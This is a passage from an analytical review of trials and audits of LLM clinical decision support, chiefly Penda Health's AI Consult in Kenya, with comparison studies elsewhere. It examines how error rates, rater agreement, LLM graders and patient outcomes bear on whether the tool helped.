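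An error rate of 57 percent is very high. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, an outside commentary, warns that unusual baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline increases absolute numbers, such as the estimate that the tool would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year at Penda, but doesn't by itself increase a relative reduction. The definition of an error may matter more, because physicians could mark down a treatment plan for missing patient education, which a prompt can easily fix. However, incorrect main diagnoses and inappropriate medicines also became less common, so the improvement was not limited to minor omissions.

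OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The authors published their code but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much the companies' interests could have affected the comparison, but they protect less against choosing favorable measures.

### Coaching and alert design

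At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits with the tool ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software logged alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with that of their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group.

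The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3 percent in the first month (interval −3.0 to 11.1) and by 12.7 percent afterwards. Korom and colleagues attribute the larger later reduction to the coaching. This is plausible, but the two intervals overlap, and Penda was also speeding up the tool and adjusting its alerts during the first month. The reduction in investigation errors was slightly larger before the coaching (13.8 percent) than after it.

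Many of the adjustments concerned when the tool should interrupt clinicians. Early tests produced too many red alerts about missing history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. In one version, acknowledging an alert triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which could produce a series of pop-ups. Penda added the green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. With badly chosen thresholds, the same model could have helped much less, even though its rubric score would have been the same.

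Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the group with the tool, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the group without it. The clinicians with the tool may have become better at medicine, at writing notes that GPT-4o does not flag, or both.

### When models rate the visits

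Korom and colleagues also gave the physicians' rating instructions to GPT-4.1 and o3. The models rated the whole set of visits rather than a sample, so their intervals are much narrower than the physicians'.

| Category | Reduction, rated by physicians | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% (42.5 to 50.2) | 46.4% (42.5 to 49.9) |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% (6.8 to 12.9) | 13.7% (9.5 to 17.6) |
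| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% (15.5 to 23.2) | 16.4% (12.7 to 19.9) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% (19.4 to 23.7) | 19.1% (17.1 to 21.1) |

The models' and physicians' estimates of the reductions were similar for investigations and diagnosis, but the models' estimates were considerably larger for history and treatment. For treatment, GPT-4.1's whole interval lies above the physicians'.

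Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference. Clinicians with AI Consult revised their notes in response to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Penda coached them to clear the tool's red alerts. Two other OpenAI models then graded the notes. If these models favor the same features in a note as GPT-4o does, they will score the revised notes too high, much as a weak grader gave undeserved points to models in the training experiments.

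A small bias in a model that checks visits for errors can make a tool look more effective than it is. Suppose physicians find treatment errors in 57 of 100 visits without the tool and in 50 of 100 with it, a reduction of 12 percent. The model's ratings match theirs except in five visits with the tool, where it misses an error because the note is well written. It therefore finds errors in 57 visits without the tool and 45 with it, a reduction of 21 percent, even though its ratings match the physicians' in 195 of 200 visits.

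Korom and colleagues also note that the models agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with one another. For errors in the history, kappa was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, 0.31 between o3 and physicians, and 0.26 between two physicians. This is weak evidence against bias. A consistent rater will usually agree with an erratic one more often than two erratic raters agree with each other, and the example above shows that the estimated benefit can be far off even when agreement is high.

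The physicians agreed only weakly with one another. Kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations, despite training and shared examples. On the five-point scales, two physicians were within one point of each other in 66 to 78 percent of cases, but two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study of written answers, raters agreed least about safety, but kappa was still 0.44 to 0.50. Judging a whole visit from a short note is probably harder than judging a written answer.

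This disagreement could also explain the models' larger estimates, because random rating mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are. If the physicians' mistakes were independent and equally common in both groups, a kappa of 0.22 would mean that they detected only about half of the true difference in treatment errors. The models might then be closer to the truth. Researchers could test this by having several physicians rate each note in a subset of visits, which would average out many of the random mistakes. If the physicians' combined ratings still showed a smaller reduction than the models' ratings, bias in the models would be the more likely explanation.

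### What a note leaves out

Even perfect raters could judge only what the clinician wrote down. To a rater, a clinician who asks about fever but doesn't record the answer looks the same as one who never asks. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record such details, so some of the 31.8 percent reduction in history errors may reflect better note-taking rather than better questioning. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it.

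Some clinicians also used to write up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, when an alert could correct the record but not the treatment. Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. The improvement in prescribing probably reflects a change in care more than the improvement in histories does, because prescriptions determine what patients receive. But the raters could not tell when a clinician had changed a note.

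The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would take about 57 hours of clinicians' time every day. Some of the benefit may come from spending longer with each patient. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with the tool even in visits of the same length, but clinicians don't choose the length of a visit at random, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.

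### Reviewers who had met the patient

The audit in Nigeria shows how much the reviewer's knowledge of the patient can matter. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM never influenced anyone's care. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

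Academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 patients from the written records. Abaluck and colleagues chose these cases because the treating physicians considered the original plan particularly harmful or saw a large change after the feedback. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reviewers | Change in the share of plans with an error, in percentage points (95% interval) | Revised plan less harmful, minus original plan less harmful, in points (95% interval) |
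| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic physicians reading records, 59 patients | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | +25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) |
| Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) |
| Physicians who had examined the patients, about 450 patients | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) | +2.8 (−3.7 to 9.3) |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement in the plans after the feedback, but the treating physicians did not. The plans had plenty of room to improve, since the treating physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original ones. After the feedback, they found slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions (down 2.5 and 2.2 points) but more tests of little clinical use (up from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients).

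As a more objective check, the research team offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whose physician had not ordered them. After the LLM's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They missed about the same number of patients with these conditions as before.

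The treating physicians may not always have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the treating physicians may have known from meeting these patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. The size of the disagreement is also uncertain because there were only 59 patients.

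LLM judges do not always exaggerate a benefit. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the harm from each plan, the reduction was again small and statistically insignificant.

These results don't show that AI Consult failed in Kenya. The Nigerian health workers had a narrower role than clinical officers and saw many patients they would normally have referred to a physician. They also used a prototype, without Penda's months of coaching and alert tuning. But the Kenyan audit relied entirely on reviewers who had never met the patients, and in Nigeria such reviewers gave the more favorable assessment.

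The Nigerian study also casts doubt on whether clinicians will filter out bad advice. The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as toward them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

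### What patients reported

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. In the Kenyan study, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The two groups also went to a pharmacist, chose to visit another clinic and returned to Penda unexpectedly at nearly identical rates.

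This result is not good evidence that the tool had no effect. The published intervals range from about 28 percent fewer patients still feeling unwell to 8 percent more, which includes a benefit as large as the reduction in treatment errors. Reliably detecting a difference between 4.3 and 3.8 percent would take about 24,000 responses per group, even without a correction for clustering. Neither group had that many visits, and only about 39 percent of patients responded to the call.

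The Devex opinion piece *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* criticizes "premature celebration" of the study. That criticism is fair with regard to patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial at the same network, also found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days.

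Patients' behavior can also give the wrong impression of the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent (6.7 to 9.4) of patients who received a medicine that a physician considered inappropriate later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent (10.4 to 14.4) of those who received only appropriate medicines. They think patients who get the medicine they want feel that the clinic has met their needs, whether or not the medicine was necessary.

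They made this comparison after seeing the data, and other explanations are possible. For example, clinicians may prescribe unnecessary antibiotics mostly for colds, which clear up anyway and give patients little reason to go elsewhere. But if getting antibiotics does keep patients from going elsewhere, a tool that stops needless prescriptions could send more of them to other clinics. Anyone who used those visits as the outcome measure would then mistake better prescribing for worse care.

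### Safety reports and harmful advice

Any member of Penda's staff can file a safety report. During the study they filed 12, seven about patients whose clinician had AI Consult and five about other patients. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool's advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. But it missed problems in three, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive stomach-infection test that the clinician had overlooked.

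In six other cases, three in each group, they judged that the tool's warnings might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. Two of these patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

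These cases are weaker evidence for the tool than they seem. About 40 percent of visits in the comparison group ended with an unresolved red alert, so some alerts would precede bad outcomes by chance. Reviewers who know that a patient died may also overestimate how much a warning would have mattered. The 12 reports in nearly 40,000 visits are also a poor measure of how often advice caused harm. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated, so staff evidently report only a tiny fraction of what goes wrong.

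In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed the system's advice in 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get it. Kenyan physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8 percent (6.5 to 9.3), and considered 37 of these cases major and 78 minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

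Penda's own review of 100 cases from the earlier version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8 percent of responses were harmful, a sample of 100 would have no harmful responses only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The reviewers probably defined harm differently. If only the major cases count, finding none in 100 would not be very surprising.

The physicians also rated 99 percent of the responses as mostly or fully consistent with local guidelines. Only 14 responses fell short of that rating, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful ones received it. Like OpenEvidence's advice to raise the furosemide dose, these responses followed guidelines but could still have harmed the patient.

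Agweyu and colleagues report that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58 percent) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final record. The tool helped reduce the risk in only 118 of the 547 visits (22 percent) where the clinician's first note raised a safety concern. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice.

That conclusion is probably too strong. When they looked again at the cases rated as major, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an incorrect treatment the clinician had already chosen. In such a case, the harmful advice appears in the final record if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice counts as followed only if the clinician changes something. Many of the major ratings were also matters of judgment, and one physician gave 10 of the 37.

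Still, clinicians ignored helpful advice in 362 visits where their original plan carried a risk. Penda's later version addressed this by giving advice automatically and requiring clinicians to acknowledge red alerts. The 2024 harm rate may not apply to this version, which also had different prompts. In the later trial, an expert panel judged most of a sample of red alerts safe and appropriate.

### What clinicians think of the tool

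Clinicians at Penda mostly like AI Consult. All 36 users who answered an anonymous survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75 percent called the improvement substantial. The other 21 users did not reply and may have been less enthusiastic. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's illness, which a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. Cases like this show that the tool can help, but they don't measure how often it does.

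Some clinicians wanted advice that better matched Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. One received red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything, and another wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead." An earlier study, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, included 42 Penda staff. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians in that study lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit local conditions, which may help explain why they also ignored good advice.

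The health workers in Nigeria were also positive. They said the LLM helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits, although the physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The workers reported LLM errors in only 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because they had to write an explanation for each one. But when they left the study, 56 percent said the LLM's feedback had contained errors.

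## A randomized trial that followed patients

The best evidence on AI Consult comes from a trial that followed the patients, because clinicians can be wrong about whether a tool helps their patients, and so can physicians who only read the notes. Agweyu and colleagues ran the trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, starting four days after the earlier study ended, and published it in Nature Medicine in June 2026. Experts gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but those clinicians' patients did not do measurably better over the next 14 days.

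### How the trial worked

A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system with the tool switched off. Research assistants enrolled 9,691 patients before their consultations and phoned them 3 and 14 days later. Neither the patients nor the assistants knew which clinicians had the tool. The assistants lost touch with 90 patients, less than 1 percent, whereas most patients in the earlier study never answered Penda's follow-up call.

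The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in. If they disagreed, a third decided.

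This is much closer to what matters to patients than a rating of notes, but it isn't a pure outcome measure, because a missed diagnosis is a fault in care whether or not it harms the patient. Some of the events can also result from good care. If a clinician explains danger signs well, more worried parents may come back. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, a hospital warning system that is not a language model. Patients it monitored were about 25 percent more likely to be moved to intensive care, and its developers regard these transfers as part of how it saves lives. The Kenyan panel could take such circumstances into account, but they would be lost in a simple count of events.

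The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the study, which makes the trial more independent than the earlier audit. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### More failures in the raw counts, fewer after adjustment

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinician had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinician did not. The raw odds ratio was therefore 1.08, which slightly favors ordinary care. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool. Neither odds ratio is statistically significant.

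The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Random assignment balanced the number of officers, but not how many patients each of them saw or where. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, the group with more patients there will have more failures whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

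| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group attended the clinic where failures were more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, and the trial's main analysis does roughly that.

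Agweyu and colleagues list the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so this explanation is an inference. The patient counts are enough to estimate how large the differences between clinics would have to be. Eight of the 16 clinics had more patients in the AI Consult group than in the comparison group. These eight account for 70 percent of all AI Consult patients but only 32 percent of comparison patients. For clinic differences alone to turn an odds ratio of 0.77 into 1.08, the failure rate at these eight clinics would need to be about 2.6 times the rate at the other eight, for example 3.4 percent against 1.3 percent. That is a large gap between clinics of the same company, but it is possible.

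The adjustment for individual officers may also have contributed to the difference between the raw and adjusted results. It gives each patient of a very busy officer less weight, so the two results would differ if a few busy officers had many failures in the AI Consult group. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each, so a handful of officers could make a noticeable difference.

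A second analysis estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favored the tool. The model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, and does so strongly when a clinic has only about a dozen failures, so the 14 favorable estimates are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

The adjusted figure is still the better estimate of the tool's effect, because where a patient lives should not count for or against the tool. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment, with an interval that includes zero effect, is weak evidence. Michigan Public's report describes the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that missed statistical significance. That description leaves out the fact that treatment failed for more patients in the group with the tool. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from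 13 fewer to one more, while the raw counts show between one and two more.

The main analysis leaves out 1,244 of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented, mostly because they then saw an officer who had not joined the trial or saw more than one officer. Patients who need a second clinician may be sicker than average. The analysis excluded similar numbers from each group for seeing more than one officer from that group (130 with the tool and 124 without it). But the assistants lost touch with about twice as many patients whose clinician had the tool (61 versus 29). With only 196 failures in the analysis, that imbalance could matter if the lost patients fared unusually badly.

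### Better notes, but little change in specific treatments

The expert panel also read the notes from 2,000 consultations. Clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and a comprehensive note (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). If the experts had considered 70 percent of diagnoses appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean they considered about 80 percent appropriate with it.

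As in the earlier audit, the ratings are limited because the panel could judge only what was in the notes. Clinicians can also copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some notes may have improved because GPT-4o wrote parts of them. According to the published methods, the panel judged treatment failures without knowing the clinician's group, but the methods do not specify whether this was also true when it rated the notes.

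The trial also checked several specific decisions, where good wording should matter less:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotics correctly given or withheld in patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
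| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Children referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

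None of these differences is statistically significant, and most of the groups are too small to detect a moderate improvement. But the interval for the antibiotic result ends at 1.55, below the 1.71 that the experts' ratings suggest for treatment plans in general, so prescribing for fever probably didn't improve as much as the rated plans did. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for an alert to change.

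The blood pressure result is based on more than 5,500 patients and makes it unlikely that the tool increased diagnoses by much. Clinicians with the tool also classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50 percent, compared with 54 percent without it). Agweyu and colleagues suspect that the tool led clinicians to classify some patients as "already diabetic" instead of "at risk", but the number with diagnosed diabetes was almost the same in both groups (32 and 33).

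Patients whose clinician had AI Consult spent an adjusted $0.15 less on antibiotics (interval $0.04 to $0.25), while GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient. The saving is meaningful because a patient's antibiotics cost less than $4 on average. However, the team did not plan this analysis in advance, and the GPT-4o cost excludes building and maintaining the software. Clinicians may also have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer.

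Patients noticed no difference. Among 826 who answered a survey, median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

To see whether the tool gave good advice and whether clinicians used it, the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. The table combines the panel's ratings with what the clinicians did.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Number | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
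| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The panel considered 91.8 percent of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In the earlier study, the first check of a field still produced a red alert in about 35 percent of visits with the tool. At these rates, 1,000 visits a day would produce about 15 unsafe or inappropriate red alerts. The review also covers only problems that AI Consult flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the tool displayed a green check mark when something was wrong.

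Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases. They followed at least part of it somewhat more often when the panel considered it safe (78 percent of cases) than when the panel considered it unsafe or inappropriate (60 percent of 42 cases). This is more reassuring than the team's 2024 review of the older version, which concluded that clinicians followed harmful advice more often than helpful advice.

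The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Its judgment depended almost entirely on whether the clinician had followed the advice in full. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 to follow it partly and 18 of the 232 to ignore it.

These numbers suggest that the clinics left a lot of good advice unused, but they may exaggerate how much. A physician who has just read a sensible recommendation will tend to see any departure from it as a mistake, but the clinician may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a drug being out of stock or a patient being unable to pay for a test. In the Nigerian study, physicians who had met the patients judged the changes to care plans less favorably than physicians who had read about them. Advice can also be safe but not useful. Njeri, the Penda clinician, told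 Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong and were helpful about half the time.

### Why patients did not do measurably better

The trial was large enough to reliably detect only a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned for treatment failures to fall by half, from 2 to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from software that reviews notes. The adjusted interval for the odds ratio has a lower limit of 0.55, so it narrowly rules out a halving but not a moderate reduction. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, a trial with this precision would reach statistical significance only about one time in three.

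Failures in the comparison group occurred at 2.0 percent, exactly the rate assumed in the sample-size calculation. The problem was therefore the effect size the trial had planned for, although the paper attributes it partly to a lower-than-expected event rate and Michigan Public gives a similar explanation.

In the earlier audit, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 12.7 percent, which gives a rough idea of what effect was realistic. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and the tool prevented the errors that lead to failures as often as it prevented others, failures would also fall by 12.7 percent, from 94 to about 82 in a group of this size. The trial would have had only about a 12 percent chance of detecting that reduction. The tool might do better if it is especially good at catching dangerous errors, or worse because many failures have nothing to do with errors.

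Most errors evidently do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits at the same company, but only about 2 percent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the trial's patients were adults under 56, and 60 percent had a fever or an infection, so many would have recovered whatever the clinician did. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, whom a missed diagnosis can harm most.

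It is a less complete explanation that clinicians ignored the tool's advice, because this accounts for a small effect better than it accounts for why the notes improved so much more than the measured decisions. Clinicians may have engaged with the tool less than in the earlier study, when Penda had coached them to respond to alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the groups in the earlier study differed by more than three minutes. But clinicians used the tool enough to improve their notes considerably. If that improvement reflected better care, patients should have gained something, even if full use would have helped them more.

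Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool may have had less to add than it would elsewhere. The high error rates in the earlier audit are evidence against this, at least for quality of care, because they show there was plenty to correct. But we can't tell from the trial what AI Consult would do in a rural public clinic without such audits and feedback. The University of Birmingham's announcement of the results, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, adds that the findings need testing in richer countries, where care is often already better.

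The model's age matters most for the question of rubric scores. The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and today's models are far better at medical questions. A stronger model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, or better judge which ones justify an interruption. But the panel considered 92 percent of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, so a better answer would often have made no difference for these alerts. The trial could not test whether a stronger model would help because, as in the earlier study, every clinician with the tool had the same model.

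Two weeks may also have been too short to show a benefit, since controlling high blood pressure prevents strokes over years. However, clinicians with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure or start treatment more often, so longer follow-up would probably not have revealed such a benefit. Informal discussion between officers at the same clinic could have hidden some of the tool's effect. A configuration error also gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, but this caused only 45 protocol violations among more than 10,000 patients.

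The most plausible reading is that AI Consult improved notes a lot and improved care somewhat less, and that most of the errors it corrected would not have harmed the patient within two weeks. The adjusted estimate makes a small benefit more likely than a small harm, but the trial did not establish a benefit.

The trial's evidence on safety is also limited. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, and the panel attributed none of the 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to it. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to the hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with nearly twice the odds of a serious event. The paper states that finding no difference does not prove the tool equally safe.

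### Other language models in working clinics and hospitals

Other studies of language models in real care mostly measured time, use or opinions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before the consultation, a chatbot called PreA interviewed two-thirds of the patients for about three and a half minutes each and wrote reports for the specialists.

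Consultations took 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7 percent. This is a solid result, although specialists also spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports. The ratings are harder to interpret. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the reports on patients who had not used PreA. But the lower-rated reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. Patients also found communication easier with PreA (3.99 versus 3.44), but they knew whether they had used it.

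Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans in specialists' clinical notes. They take this as a sign that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. It also suggests that PreA saved time without changing treatment, in which case patients' health, which the trial did not measure, would be unlikely to differ much.

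*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a second Chinese trial, in which all 2,113 participants received a chatbot and half were randomly assigned to watch short videos on how to use it. The trial had no group without the chatbot because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded. It can therefore show whether the videos helped but not whether the chatbot did.

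The main measure was a rating, based on the conversation, of how well participants understood their health needs. It averaged 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without them. People who had watched the videos also wrote and received more text. This fits the British study, in which members of the public often left out important symptoms, and it suggests that a little instruction can improve what they get from a model. Li and colleagues did not track what participants did next or whether they recovered. They also report that every chatbot response, across more than 21,000 conversational turns, was safe and free of invented facts, which probably means that their check missed some problems.

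Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, tested SHAKED, a system that combines several language models, in one of two parallel emergency units for four weeks. The results appeared in Nature Medicine as *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026). Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, according to *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026). Yet the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and the time needed for specialist consultations fell by 9.4 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The study covered 1,138 patients and found no adverse events, but it did not report whether patients recovered better.

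Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60 percent of patients in the first hour would open it for about 13 percent in the eighth. Doctors were more willing to use it for radiology consultations, where Yesil thinks it saved them more effort. A rubric that grades SHAKED's answers would give the same score at the start and end of a shift.

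The hospital's public claims were much more favorable than these results. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), published a month before the study, the developers say that SHAKED cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Those figures may come from the longer period since the hospital introduced the system, but there was no comparison unit, so other changes at the hospital could explain them.

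Use does not always decline. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot) reports sustained use of an assistant that clinicians could open within patients' records. It helped them find information and write documents, which they may want more at the end of a shift than a second opinion.

Language models have also received some of their best ratings for writing documents. In a London study, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) compared 645 hospital discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini with 649 written by clinicians. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that reviewers were 22 percentage points more likely to accept the model's drafts with few or no changes. They scored 26.2 percent of the drafts 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1 percent of the clinicians'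 summaries.

Reviewers worked from records of past admissions, and no patient went home with one of the drafts, although the headline calls the study a trial. The harm scores are the reviewers' predictions. A missing drug dose may look dangerous to a reviewer but cause no trouble if the family doctor already knows it. A fluent summary can also contain a wrong dose that nobody questions.

A pilot at Stanford did use such drafts in live care. Over ten weeks, 11 hospital doctors worked with a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they used its text in 57 percent of 384 discharges and that the main concern was missing details. The doctors reported less burnout. The potential for harm appeared low, but this too was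 a rating rather than a count of patients harmed.

Doctors' approval is a particularly doubtful substitute for patient outcomes. In *Real world human LLM interactions*, physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers. In a blinded stage, physicians did not prefer the models' answers to answers from other sources. The researchers concluded that satisfaction alone may not reliably validate such tools.

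## Which rewarded behaviors plausibly help patients

A rubric score combines points for several behaviors, and the evidence of benefit is much stronger for some than for others. The table rates each behavior in one of three ways. "Supported" means users were measurably better off with the behavior in some respect, even if nobody tracked their health. "Plausible" means there is a sensible reason to expect a benefit, but no study has properly tested it. "No visible benefit" means rubrics reward the behavior, or at least don't discourage it, but the available studies show mainly drawbacks.

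| Behavior | How it could help | Main cost | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating an emergency referral clearly | The patient reaches care in time | Needless emergency visits | Plausible |
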